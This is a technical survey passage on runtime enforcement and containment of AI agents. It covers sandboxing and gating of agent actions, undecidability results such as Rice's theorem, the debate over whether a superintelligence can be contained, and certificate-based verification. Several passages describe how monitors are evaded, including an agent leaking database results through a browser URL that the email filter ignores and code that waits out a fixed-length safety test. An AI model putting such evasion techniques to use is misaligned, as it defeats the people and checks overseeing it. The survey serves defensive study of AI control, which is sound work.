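The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not a renewal property. Suppose a program opens file 1, opens file 2, closes file 1, opens file 3, closes file 2, and continues this way forever. It closes every file it opens, but after the first step at least one file is always open. An edit automaton that holds back actions until every opened file is closed would never release them, so it would block a program that obeys the rule.

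Delaying an action also works only if the program can continue without the action's real effects. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a gate cannot report an email as sent while holding it back, then wait to see what the program does with the reply, because an unsent email gets no reply. Some actions also have different effects if they happen later.

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language-model agents that run shell commands. Their system runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, so the real files do not change, and a local proxy holds outgoing network requests. Tether records the system calls to determine what the command does. If the rules allow all of it, Tether copies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

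In one example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside website but must not send out the company's inventory. Tether allows the agent to upload the report. It also allows the agent to copy the inventory into the report file, but labels the file as sensitive and blocks the same upload command when the agent runs it again. A security automaton that recorded only whether the agent had read the inventory would have to block all later uploads, while Tether can still allow the agent to upload other files.

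System calls do not show what a program does with data in its memory. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if the script wrote something unrelated. It enforces a stricter safety property in place of a rule about information flow, so it sometimes blocks harmless commands.

Engineers can also use the proof assistant Lean to prove that a set of detailed rules implies a broader one, such as "no network access after reading a sensitive file". The proof doesn't cover the translation of system calls into actions, which Sistla and colleagues instead tested with randomly generated sequences of file operations. Tether can discard file changes, but it cannot recall a network request once the proxy has forwarded it.

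### Gates before irreversible actions

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies gates for irreversible tool calls, such as payments. Such a gate cannot let the agent continue as if a call had happened and decide later whether to allow it.

A *good prefix* is a finite sequence of actions that could still continue into a run that obeys the rule. Ray proves that, if at least one run obeys a rule, a gate can enforce the rule soundly and transparently if and only if it is a safety property and an algorithm can recognise its good prefixes. Enforceable rules include a daily limit on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access.

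A gate for a rule that meets these conditions is easy to build. It tracks the actions so far and blocks any action that would stop the sequence from being a good prefix.

To prove the converse, suppose that a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then some run breaks the rule even though every finite prefix of it is good. Let an agent propose the actions of this run one at a time. At each step, the actions so far and the new proposal could still begin a run that obeys the rule, so a transparent gate has to allow the proposal. The gate therefore allows the whole run, which breaks the rule, so the gate is not sound.

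The gate also provides an algorithm for recognising good prefixes. A finite sequence is a good prefix exactly when the gate allows all of its actions, proposed one by one in order.

Ray applies the theorem to the rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed. Suppose two agents both start by proposing a payment. One then proposes the confirmation, and the other does nothing more. The gate has to decide on the payment before it can tell the agents apart. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with the agent that would have obeyed the rule. If it allows the payment, the other agent breaks the rule, and the gate cannot get the money back.

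Replacing the payment does not help, because a different action would interfere with the agent that obeys the rule, and an equivalent payment would leave the problem unchanged. Ray shows that deciding at random does not help either if the gate must be sound and transparent with probability 1.

An edit automaton could enforce this rule by holding the payment until the agent proposes the confirmation and then releasing both. But this fails if the confirmation comes from a bank that must receive the payment first. If each payment needs its own confirmation, overlapping payments can cause the same problem as the overlapping files.

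Ray's theorem assumes that the gate can always block an action and that blocking has no effect on the outside world. This is often reasonable for tool calls, since a blocked email changes nothing outside the agent, but not for a moving cart. The theorem does not cover rules with real-time deadlines. "Confirm every payment within an hour" is a safety property, but the gate cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. The theorem also assumes that the gate has correct information about each action, which is hard to guarantee when a rule depends on the meaning of a message.

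An engineer can often replace a liveness rule with a similar safety property. For example, once the agent has made a payment, the gate could block every action except the confirmation. The agent could still stop there and leave the payment unconfirmed. Schneider gives a similar example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A gate can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it. If the confirmation can come first, the gate can instead block each payment until the agent has confirmed it. Every payment made will then have a confirmation, though an agent that stops early may confirm a payment it never makes.

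## What do the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out?

Rice's theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem rule out a single procedure that examines any program and always reaches the right verdict on its behaviour. No analysis can determine in advance which programs will try to write to the boot sector, for example, but a gate can still stop a program from doing so. People sometimes cite these results as proof that nobody can control an advanced AI system, which is a broader claim than they support.

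### A program that does harm only if another one halts

Turing's argument starts by supposing that a checker could decide, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. We could then write a program G that takes the text of a program p and uses the checker to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If the checker's answer is yes, G loops forever, and if the answer is no, G halts. When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so no such checker exists.

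Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extend this result to safety with a program called HaltHarm. It takes a program T and an input I, and does two things:

1. It runs T on I, with no connection to the outside world.
2. It carries out a harmful action.

T cannot do harm because it runs in isolation. HaltHarm takes the harmful action only after T halts on I, so it does harm exactly when T halts on I. If a checker could decide for every program and input whether running the program would do harm, we could use it on HaltHarm to decide the halting problem. The halting problem is undecidable, so no such checker exists.

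As with halting, many individual cases are easy, but the checker would have to give the right answer for every T.

### Rice's theorem

The proof works just as well if the harmful action is replaced with printing a poem. Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in 1953. In the standard form given in *The Two Boundaries*, it states that for any non-trivial extensional property of computable functions, the set of programs whose functions have that property is undecidable. This involves three conditions:

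- The question covers arbitrary programs, meaning every program in a general-purpose language, with no limit on time or memory.
- The property is non-trivial, so some programs have it and others don't.
- The property is *extensional*, which means that it depends on a program's behaviour and not on its text. Two programs that behave the same way on every input either both have the property or both lack it.

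To prove the theorem, let Q be such a property and let z be a program that runs forever without doing anything visible. Suppose z lacks Q. If z has Q, we can use the property of lacking Q instead, because an algorithm that decides one also decides the other. Since Q is non-trivial, some program q has it. For any program M and input w, we can build a program r that runs M on w, hiding everything M does, and then behaves exactly like q if M halts.

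If M halts on w, r behaves like q and so has Q; otherwise, r behaves like z and lacks Q. A checker for Q would therefore decide whether M halts on w, which no algorithm can do for all M and w. HaltHarm is the case where q carries out the harmful action.

The proof fails if any condition is missing. No cart policy that always gives the same action in the same state can run an arbitrary program M, so r is not in that restricted class. If the property is trivial, no suitable q exists.

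The third condition excludes properties of a program's text, such as "the text contains no disk-write instruction", which a checker can decide by reading the program. If q contains such an instruction, then r contains it too, whether or not M halts, so the checker's verdict doesn't help determine whether M halts. "Halts within 100 steps" is also outside the theorem, because two programs can produce the same results in different numbers of steps. Alfonseca and colleagues omit this condition when they describe the theorem as covering any non-trivial property of a program. Their conclusion about harm doesn't depend on the omission, because harm is a matter of behaviour.

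Rice's original theorem concerns the outputs that programs compute. To apply it to agents, *The Two Boundaries* treats a program as a function from its input to both an output and a record of its actions. Compliance with a rule about actions is then a property of the function the program computes, as the theorem requires.

### Can a superintelligence be contained?

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the harm result to superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy must predict harm before deciding whether to block the machine, and the HaltHarm proof shows that no algorithm can predict harm for arbitrary programs.

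"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" extends its argument from arbitrary programs to one superintelligent machine by assuming that the machine can run any program on any input, since its own program and the world it responds to are arbitrarily complex. Predicting the machine's behaviour would then include predicting the behaviour of every program, so the paper concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

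They also consider verifying only a restricted class of programs, which has worked for applications such as train scheduling. They reject this for superintelligence because a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. They add that, by Rice's theorem, we may not even be able to tell when a machine is superintelligent. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, similarly concludes that no computable procedure can certify artificial general intelligence both soundly and completely, even if the agent runs it on itself.

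The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge disputed the conclusion about containment soon after it appeared. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that designers do not need to judge arbitrary programs, because they choose a particular program and can choose one that is easy to analyse. Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers have proved that a particular operating system was implemented correctly.

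CSER also challenges the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. Designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and one that could run them would still have reasons to choose some over others. Similarly, a person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any program by hand, but people do not pick programs at random. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may still have unintended consequences that are hard to predict in practice.

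A good reply to the point about particular programs is that HaltHarm is itself a particular program, and a very short one. No algorithm can decide, for every possible input, how it will behave, because the input includes another program. A language-model agent that can run code is in a similar position, because its designers don't choose all the code it will later write, download or receive from users. *The Two Boundaries* notes that nearly all deployed AI systems use general-purpose languages such as Python and JavaScript. An AI that never ran arbitrary code would be easier to analyse, but it could not do much of the work that people now give to coding agents.

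However, running arbitrary code does not by itself make safety undecidable. If we delete the harmful action from HaltHarm, the program still runs whatever T it receives, but T is isolated from the outside world, so the program is safe on every input. The difficulty arises only when the result of an unrestricted computation can trigger a harmful action, and a designer can put a gate between the two. In the proof, the harmful action is a single explicit operation, which a gate could recognise and block without predicting whether T will halt.

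The cart shield's guarantee holds for any policy, so it still holds when the policy runs arbitrary programs between proposals, as long as the shield brakes when no proposal arrives in time.

Real-world harm seldom comes from a single operation labelled as harmful. It may result from a series of actions that each look harmless, and a gate needs a good enough model of the world to stop them in time. A superintelligent agent might well find harmful plans that the model does not cover. This may be the best reason to doubt that containment would work, but it arises from gaps in the gate's model and is unrelated to the halting problem.

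The definition of containment also requires more than safety, because the control strategy must let every harmless program act. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that, at best, any check for harm will have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate. But designers can choose which kind of error to accept. A checker that rejects every program it cannot prove safe will never admit a harmful one, and it errs only by rejecting harmless ones. In the extreme case it rejects everything, which is safe but useless. The theorem does not establish how many useful programs a safe checker has to reject, which is the practical question.

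Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that these programs will not cause a catastrophe. They doubt the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it would be just as reasonable if the halting problem were decidable, because a correct algorithm might still take too long to be useful.

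### Predicting an action and intercepting it

*The Two Boundaries* applies Rice's theorem to the governance of AI agents, by which it means control over actions such as database writes and messages. It draws three conclusions about what is impossible in general:

- No static analysis can determine whether an arbitrary program will break a rule.
- No runtime monitor can determine whether an arbitrary program's next action will break a rule.
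- No content filter can determine whether an arbitrary output violates a constraint on its meaning.

The conclusion about static analysis follows directly from Rice's theorem. Whether the conclusion about monitors is true depends on when the monitor has to decide. For example, a rule might forbid writing to the boot sector, and a program might run a Turing machine M on input w and then write there if M halts.

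| Question | When it arises | Can an algorithm always answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Will this program ever write to the boot sector? | Before the program runs | No |
| Will its next write be to the boot sector? | While the program is still computing | No |
| Is the write it has just requested to the boot sector? | When the program requests the write | Yes |

The claim is therefore correct for a monitor that predicts actions and wrong for a gate that intercepts them.

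*The Two Boundaries* itself relies on interception. It calls a monitor that can block actions a governance boundary, not just a monitor. In the design it recommends, programs can compute freely but cannot act directly. They submit a structured description of each action, and the boundary checks whether the program has permission before carrying the action out. This check is decidable because it depends on the request and not on the program that produced it. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't rule this design out, although the paper's conclusion about monitors, quoted alone, could easily suggest that it does.

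The check is simple only if the request is simple. If an agent asks permission to run a script, the request contains an arbitrary program, and deciding in advance whether that program is safe is again undecidable. The gate can instead intercept the script's actions, as Tether does with shell commands.

Rice's theorem concerns programs, so the conclusion about content filters does not follow from it. A finished output is a finite text. There are only finitely many texts up to any given length, so a list of correct verdicts exists in principle, though it would be far too long to write down. The practical obstacle, which *The Two Boundaries* also identifies, is that nobody has a formal definition of "harmful" or "private" that works for ordinary language. The theorem does apply if the output is itself a program and the filter has to judge what it will do when it runs.

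Some monitoring failures have nothing to do with undecidability. In one example from *The Two Boundaries*, a filter checks an agent's outgoing emails for sensitive information, but the agent puts the results of a database query into a web address and opens it with its browser, which the filter does not check. By the paper's calculation, a monitor with a 1% chance of missing each action, independently of the others, has a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 actions. An attacker who knows which actions the monitor misses can evade it much more reliably.

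### What finite evidence can confirm

A checker that cannot always decide might still confirm one of the two answers. Pérez-Acle examines whether this is possible for a gatekeeper that can read a program's code and run it, with no time limit. Every verdict must come with a *certificate*, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, a certificate that a program performs a forbidden operation could be the number of steps the program runs before doing so.

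If every program in a set has a certificate and no other program does, the set is confirmable, because an algorithm can go through all possible certificates until it finds a valid one. Conversely, every confirmable set has certificates of this kind. Pérez-Acle asks which sets are confirmable for three rules:

- Prohibition: the program never performs a certain forbidden operation.
- Confidentiality: the program publishes the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it receives.
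- Guaranteed response: the program eventually answers every input.

| Rule | Are violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Guaranteed response | No | No |

Each "no" in the table has a proof like the one for HaltHarm. We build a program from M and w that belongs to the set exactly when M never halts on w. If the set were confirmable, we could confirm every case in which a program never halts, which is impossible.

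For the prohibition, the program runs M on w and then performs the forbidden operation. It complies exactly when M never halts on w, so no algorithm can confirm compliance whenever it holds. We can confirm any violation, however, by running the program until it performs the forbidden operation.

For confidentiality, suppose the secret is 0 or 1. One program runs M on w and publishes the secret if M halts. It complies exactly when M never halts, because it then publishes nothing, whatever the secret is. To show that leaks are not confirmable either, Pérez-Acle uses a program that publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it runs M on w and publishes 0 only if M halts. If M never halts, the program leaks the secret, because it publishes 0 when the secret is 0 and nothing when the secret is 1. Confirming this leak would require confirming that M never halts.

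This result assumes an observer who sees the published values and their order but not their timing, and who cannot tell a program that has stopped from one that is still running. Changing what the observer can see would change how hard the question is.

Guaranteed response requires a program to answer every input. Consider a program that takes a number n as input and runs M on w for n steps. It loops forever if M has halted by then, and otherwise answers 0. If M halts after 1,000 steps, for example, the program answers only the inputs from 0 to 999. It answers every input exactly when M never halts, so compliance is not confirmable. A second program ignores its input, runs M on w and answers once M halts. It breaks the rule exactly when M never halts, so violations are not confirmable either.

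Confidentiality and guaranteed response are also harder to decide than the prohibition in a stronger sense. Pérez-Acle proves that a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem would be enough to decide the prohibition, but not confidentiality or guaranteed response.

For a rule about visible behaviour, compliance is confirmable if and only if an algorithm can list finite records of events such that a program complies exactly when its behaviour begins with one of them. The same test applies to violations. If a rule forbids an operation, a record containing that operation shows that the program broke the rule, whatever it does later. No finite record can show that a program will never perform the operation, or that it will answer infinitely many inputs.

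Under any rule, a program that runs forever without doing anything visible is either compliant or in violation. Whichever set contains this program is not confirmable unless it contains every program, because a program that has done nothing so far may still act later. An engineer who wants confirmable compliance therefore has to require a visible action. For example, a rule might require a program to publish a signed statement before it does anything else. Watching the program's first visible action can confirm compliance, and a program that stays silent forever does not comply.

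### Every rulebook leaves out a safe program

A gatekeeper could use a long list of methods for proving programs safe and hope that the list covers every safe program. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that any such list leaves out. Let a *rulebook* be a program that checks safety certificates, and call it *sound* if it never certifies an unsafe program. For any sound rulebook, we can write a program q with these instructions:

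1. Go through all possible certificates, looking for one that the rulebook accepts as proof that q is safe.
2. If there is one, perform the forbidden operation.

By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can refer to its own text in this way. If the rulebook accepted a certificate for q, q would find it and perform the forbidden operation. The rulebook would then have certified an unsafe program, which is impossible if the rulebook is sound. So no such certificate exists, and q is safe because it searches forever.

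The program q consists of the rulebook's code and a fixed amount of extra code. A sound rulebook of n bits therefore leaves out a safe program of n bits plus a constant. The same holds for confidentiality and guaranteed response, where every sound rulebook also fails to identify some violation of about its own length.

The argument above proves that q is safe, but it assumes that the rulebook is sound. A larger rulebook could include this assumption and certify q, but if the larger rulebook is sound, it fails to certify another safe program constructed in the same way. Every sound rulebook fails to certify infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only finitely many, we could add them and obtain a sound and complete rulebook, which is impossible.

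Alfonseca and colleagues draw a similar lesson from *busy beavers*. A busy beaver is a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) that writes the most symbols before halting of any halting machine with the same number of states. For any fixed number of states, some algorithm correctly identifies the busy beavers, but no single algorithm works for every number. The algorithms needed become more complex without limit as the number of states grows.

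Pérez-Acle built the program q for each of four simple sound rulebooks, one of which certifies any program whose text does not contain the forbidden operation. The rulebooks were 64 to 409 characters long, and the extra code added 938 to 949 characters, so it made up most of q for rulebooks this small. No rulebook certified its own q, and none of the four programs performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

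These programs do no useful work, so a gatekeeper would lose nothing by rejecting them. The theorem does not show how many useful programs a good rulebook must exclude.

### A program whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture

Today's gatekeepers also cannot determine whether some short, readable programs are safe. In 1742, Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as in 8 = 3 + 5. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upward and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, so the program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true.

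Goldbach's conjecture was still open in early December 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026). The weaker version states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two positive whole numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. A prime has one prime factor, so Goldbach's conjecture implies the weaker version. The reverse does not hold, because numbers such as 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 also have an odd number of prime factors. A 2024 proof covered only sufficiently large even numbers and assumed the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The new proof covers every even number greater than 2 without that assumption, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

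Testing has not shown whether the program will ever violate the invariant. Pérez-Acle ran it with limits from 10 steps to a million, and it passed every time. The longest run checked every even number up to 2,000,004, but earlier researchers had already checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding a counterexample. A similar program based on the false claim that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001, so the test can catch a violation that occurs within its limit.

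A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would allow a gatekeeper to certify this program, though other safe programs would remain uncertified.

If a proof does arrive, the gatekeeper also has to check that it proves the right statement. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. It required only that subtracting the target from the sum of two primes give zero, not that the sum equal the target. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers returns zero whenever the true result would be negative, so 3 + 3 satisfied the condition for every even target from 6 upwards. All six proof-checking programs accepted the proof, which was correct for the statement as written. In a separate calculation covering 999,998 targets, 3 + 3 equalled only one of them, 6.

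### How often do random programs cause trouble?

CSER argued that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Pérez-Acle provides some evidence on this by testing 2.2 million random programs for a simple computer with three memory registers, with 200,000 programs at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. The instructions could copy, add or subtract one, compare, jump, publish a value or perform a forbidden operation.

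About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps caught every unsafe four-instruction program but missed more unsafe programs as the programs got longer.

| Steps in the test | Unsafe programs missed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% at 24 instructions |
| 16 | 2.9% at 24 instructions |
| 32 | 0.2% at 24 instructions |
| 64 | Two programs |
| 128 or more | None |

Most unsafe programs performed the forbidden operation almost at once. The median violation came between step 2 and step 6 at every length, and the latest came at step 123. Pérez-Acle did not rely on timeouts and counted a program only if there was conclusive evidence of whether it was safe, for example because it halted, returned to an earlier state or contained no forbidden operation. The results leave out the programs that these methods could not settle, which may include some with very late violations.

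A programmer can write a program to defeat any test of fixed length. One of Pérez-Acle's programs counts down from a number d and performs the forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. With d = 63, that is step 129, just after a 128-step test ends. A longer test would catch this program, but the programmer can choose a larger d. The theorems concern this worst case, in which the checker must be right about every program, including those written to deceive it. The random sample shows that such long delays are rare among programs that nobody designed.

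For confidentiality, tests of 128 steps or more missed no leaks, but they still rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. Every program wrongly rejected after 1,024 or 4,096 steps published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds. If one run has published ten zeros and the other five when the test stops, their outputs differ and the program is rejected. Stopping later doesn't help, because by the time the slower run has published ten zeros, the faster one has published more.

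These percentages can't be used as estimates for deployed agents. Random instructions are a poor model of the code an agent writes, which has a purpose and may run for billions of steps before it does anything important. A 128-step test would miss a harmful action that depends on a date, a particular file or a message that arrives days later. The random programs also weren't designed to avoid detection, but an attacker who knows the length of the test can write code that waits until it is over.

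## Do coinductive proofs avoid undecidability?

Coinductive proofs do not avoid undecidability. Every safe program has a coinductive certificate, but no language whose certificates an algorithm can check can express one for every safe program. Coinduction is still useful because it separates finding a proof from checking it, and checking is often much easier.

### Every safe program has a certificate

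For a fixed program, a coinductive certificate is a set X of permitted states that contains the starting state and that the program never leaves.

If a program is safe, the set of all states it reaches is a certificate. Every state in the set is permitted, and the state that follows it is also in the set because the program reaches that state too. The same argument works with disturbances if the set includes every state they could lead to.

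This does not make the proof easier to find. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program that searches for a counterexample has a certificate, the set of states it passes through as it checks 4, 6, 8 and so on. But proving that all these states are permitted means proving that the search never succeeds, which is the conjecture itself.

The certificate has a short description, "the states this program reaches", but there is no general way to check that a set described like this contains only permitted states.

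### Why no checkable language covers them all

Suppose a language of certificates had two properties. An algorithm could always determine, in finite time, whether a given text is a valid certificate for a given program, and every safe program had a valid certificate. We could then confirm that a machine never halts:

1. Take any machine M and input w, and write a program p that runs M on w and performs a forbidden operation if M halts. This program is safe exactly when M never halts on w.
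2. Go through all the texts in the language, shortest first, and check whether each is a valid certificate for p.
3. If M never halts, p is safe, so the search eventually finds a certificate. If M halts, p is unsafe and has no certificate, because coinduction is sound.

No procedure can confirm non-halting for every program, so no language can both be checkable and cover every program that never halts. Lists of states are easy to check, but they cover only programs that reach finitely many states. Pérez-Acle notes that a formula of ordinary arithmetic can define exactly which programs are safe, but that no procedure can check whether a given program satisfies it.

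An engineer could attach a formal proof that X ⊆ F(X), written for a proof checker such as Lean. This covers more programs, because an algorithm can check a proof of the inclusion even when it could not decide by itself whether the inclusion holds. But the set and its proof together form a checkable certificate, so by the argument above, some safe programs have no such proof. Randomness does not help either, because Pérez-Acle shows that we could turn any randomised procedure that judges every program correctly with probability at least 2/3 into a deterministic one that is always right.

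### An iteration that never finishes

The fixed-point iteration that computes the viability kernel always stops on a finite model. On an infinite one, it may run forever. Suppose a counter n drops by one at each step and 0 is forbidden. The permitted set K contains the numbers from 1 upwards, and the iteration gives

- K: n ≥ 1
- F(K): n ≥ 2
- F²(K): n ≥ 3

and so on. After k rounds the set is n ≥ k + 1, which is never empty. But the greatest fixed point is empty, because a counter that starts at n reaches 0 after n steps. A program that waits for two equal sets in a row will wait forever. If someone stops it after 1,000 rounds and treats the remaining states as safe, it will be wrong about all of them.

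In this example, no number survives every round, so the states common to all the sets are the right answer. These common states can be the wrong answer when the agent has infinitely many actions. Suppose we add a state s in which the agent chooses the counter's starting value. The agent can survive any finite number of steps by choosing a large enough value, so s is in every set of the sequence. But the counter eventually reaches 0 whatever value the agent chooses, so s is not in the greatest fixed point. Removing s takes one more application of F after infinitely many rounds, which is why Cousot and Cousot's version of the iteration continues past every finite stage.

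A certificate can sometimes settle a case even though the iteration never ends. Suppose the counter has a switch set permanently to rise or fall. The iteration still runs forever because of the falling counters. But the set of states where the switch is on rise and n ≥ 1 passes the one-step check, so every rising counter that starts at 1 or more is safe.

### Finding a certificate

If an algorithm can check any certificate in a language, it can find one when one exists by trying every candidate. *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems* (2017) makes this point about most classes of sets that program-analysis tools use. If no certificate exists, the search never ends. The *Monniaux problem* is to decide whether a certificate of a given kind exists. *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (2019) treats it as a family of problems that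 differ mainly in which sets can serve as certificates and which functions and conditions the program's steps can use.

Whether an algorithm can decide if a certificate exists may depend on whether the certificate's size is limited. Program-analysis tools often look for certificates that are convex polyhedra, which are sets defined by linear inequalities. If we fix a maximum number of inequalities over the real numbers, we can treat their coefficients as unknowns. The claim that some coefficients pass the check at every state is then a single statement about real numbers, which an algorithm can decide for linear or polynomial dynamics. But Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in static analysis by abstract interpretation, a personal point of view*, reports that without a limit on the number of inequalities, no algorithm is known for any nontrivial class of programs. Monniaux tried and failed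 to prove that none exists for linear systems. The 2017 paper proves this only for systems with nonlinear arithmetic.

A safe system may also have no certificate of the kind that a tool looks for. Take a sequence in which each term is the previous term minus twice the one before it:

1, 1, −1, −3, −1, 5, 7, −3, −17, …

Suppose the value 0 is forbidden. The state is a pair of consecutive terms (a, b), and the next state is (b, b − 2a). "Both numbers are odd" is a certificate, because b − 2a is odd whenever b is odd, and 0 is even.

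No finite combination of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers can serve as a certificate here. The certificate would have to exclude every pair that leads to 0 at some later step, and these pairs form infinitely many lines through the origin, with one between any two directions. A set defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities has only finitely many connected pieces, and each piece would have to lie along a single direction to avoid crossing an excluded line. But the pairs in the sequence point in infinitely many directions, so the set cannot contain them all.

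Almagor, Chistikov and colleagues (2018), in *O-Minimal Invariants for Linear Loops*, study a wider class of certificates for linear systems, called *o-minimal* sets. On the real line, each of these sets is a finite collection of points and intervals. *What's Decidable about Discrete Linear Dynamical Systems?* (2022) reports that an algorithm can decide whether a linear system with a known starting state has a certificate in this class, if polynomial equations and inequalities define the forbidden set. Whenever such a certificate exists, there is also one defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. The sequence above has no certificate in this class, although it is safe.

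The *Skolem Problem* is to decide whether a given linear recurrence sequence of integers ever reaches 0. *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026) describes it as equivalent to deciding whether a simple loop with linear updates and a linear stopping condition terminates. The problem was still open in September 2026. According to *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026), algorithms are known when each term depends on at most the previous four, but none is known for sequences that need five or more. So nobody has a general method for deciding safety even for a system whose state is five numbers, with fixed linear rules, no disturbances and no choices.

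### Which certificates an algorithm can check

Whether an algorithm can always check X ⊆ F(X) depends on the mathematics needed to describe X, the permitted set and the dynamics. The main cases for a fixed policy are as follows.

| Dynamics | Certificate | Can an algorithm always check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | List of states | Yes |
| Linear or piecewise linear | Linear inequalities | Yes |
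| Polynomial, over the real numbers | Polynomial inequalities | Yes |
| Polynomial, over the integers | Polynomial inequalities | No |
| Involving exponentials, over the real numbers | Polynomial inequalities | Unknown |
| Involving exponentials and sines, over the real numbers | Formulas with the same functions | No |

*Piecewise-linear* dynamics follow a different linear rule in each region, such as "subtract one if n is positive, otherwise stay at 0". A checker can verify a certificate one region at a time, but finding one is harder. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a program with two counters, which it can raise, lower and compare with 0, can perform any computation. Such programs are piecewise linear, so their safety is undecidable, and some of the safe ones have no certificate made of linear inequalities.

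Whether a checker can always verify a polynomial certificate depends on the type of number it uses. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026) recounts that Tarski gave an algorithm that decides every statement about addition, multiplication and order on the real numbers. No such algorithm exists for the integers. A checker can confirm that an integer certificate is wrong by trying states until one fails, but it cannot always confirm that a certificate is right.

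When the policy is a neural network, the answer depends on its *activation function*, the function each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines verification as deciding whether some input and its output satisfy a given condition. To check a certificate X, the condition is that the input is a state in X and the output is an action that leads outside X.

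The most common activation function, ReLU, returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and an algorithm can always determine whether it satisfies a set of linear conditions. This problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponentially long in the worst case.

Sigmoid and tanh networks use smooth functions built from exponentials, such as σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1). Tarski asked whether his algorithm could be extended to exponentials, and the question is still open. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026), a physics paper that uses this branch of logic, lists a positive answer as a conjecture. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in the 1990s that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials in number theory, is true.

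Isac and colleagues prove that verification is decidable for networks that can combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic activation function if and only if Tarski's question has a positive answer. One direction is straightforward, because a formula with exponentials can describe any such network. The other direction requires networks to express the product of two variables, but a network can directly multiply a variable only by a fixed weight. Exponentials and logarithms make the product possible, since xy = exp(ln x + ln y) for positive numbers.

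*Verisig* (2018) describes two ways around the open question. Verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the weights. For deeper networks, an algorithm can always reach an answer if it may loosen every constraint by a small amount δ. This can cause false alarms when a certificate only just holds, but an engineer can often avoid them by choosing a certificate with enough margin that even the loosened constraints have no violation. Isac and colleagues note that finding a network's output range is still NP-complete even when a fixed error is allowed.

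Adding the sine function, π and the logarithm of 2 makes the theory of the real numbers undecidable. This is roughly because sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is an integer, so formulas about real numbers can then express undecidable questions about integers.

### Certificates for safety probabilities

Even when safety is decidable, checking a proof separately from finding it protects against bugs in the program that finds it. Chatterjee and colleagues do this for *Markov decision processes*, in which each action can lead to several next states with known probabilities. The agent on slippery tiles beside lava was one such process.

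A certificate gives each state s a number x(s) between 0 and 1 as a lower bound on the probability that the best policy stays safe forever from s. The number must be 0 in every failure state. In every other state, at least one action must lead to next states whose average number, weighted by probability, is at least x(s). The true safety probabilities are the greatest fixed point of the operation that gives each failure state 0 and every other state the highest such average over its actions. By coinduction, any numbers that pass the check are therefore valid lower bounds.

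One of the paper's examples has three states. If we treat its target as a failure, these are a safe resting place z, a failure t and a starting state s. One action in s leads to each of the three states with probability 1/3, and the other leads straight to t. Let x(z) = 1, x(s) = 1/2 and x(t) = 0. The first action gives an average of

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/2,

which equals x(s), so the agent can stay safe with probability at least 1/2.

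Proving that no policy can achieve a lower risk of failure requires more evidence. If an agent can wait in a state forever, the risk assigned to that state only has to equal itself, so a certificate could assign it any value. The certificate therefore needs a second number for each state, which bounds the state's distance from failure. If a state's assigned risk is positive, this distance must be finite, and every action must have some chance of leading closer to failure.

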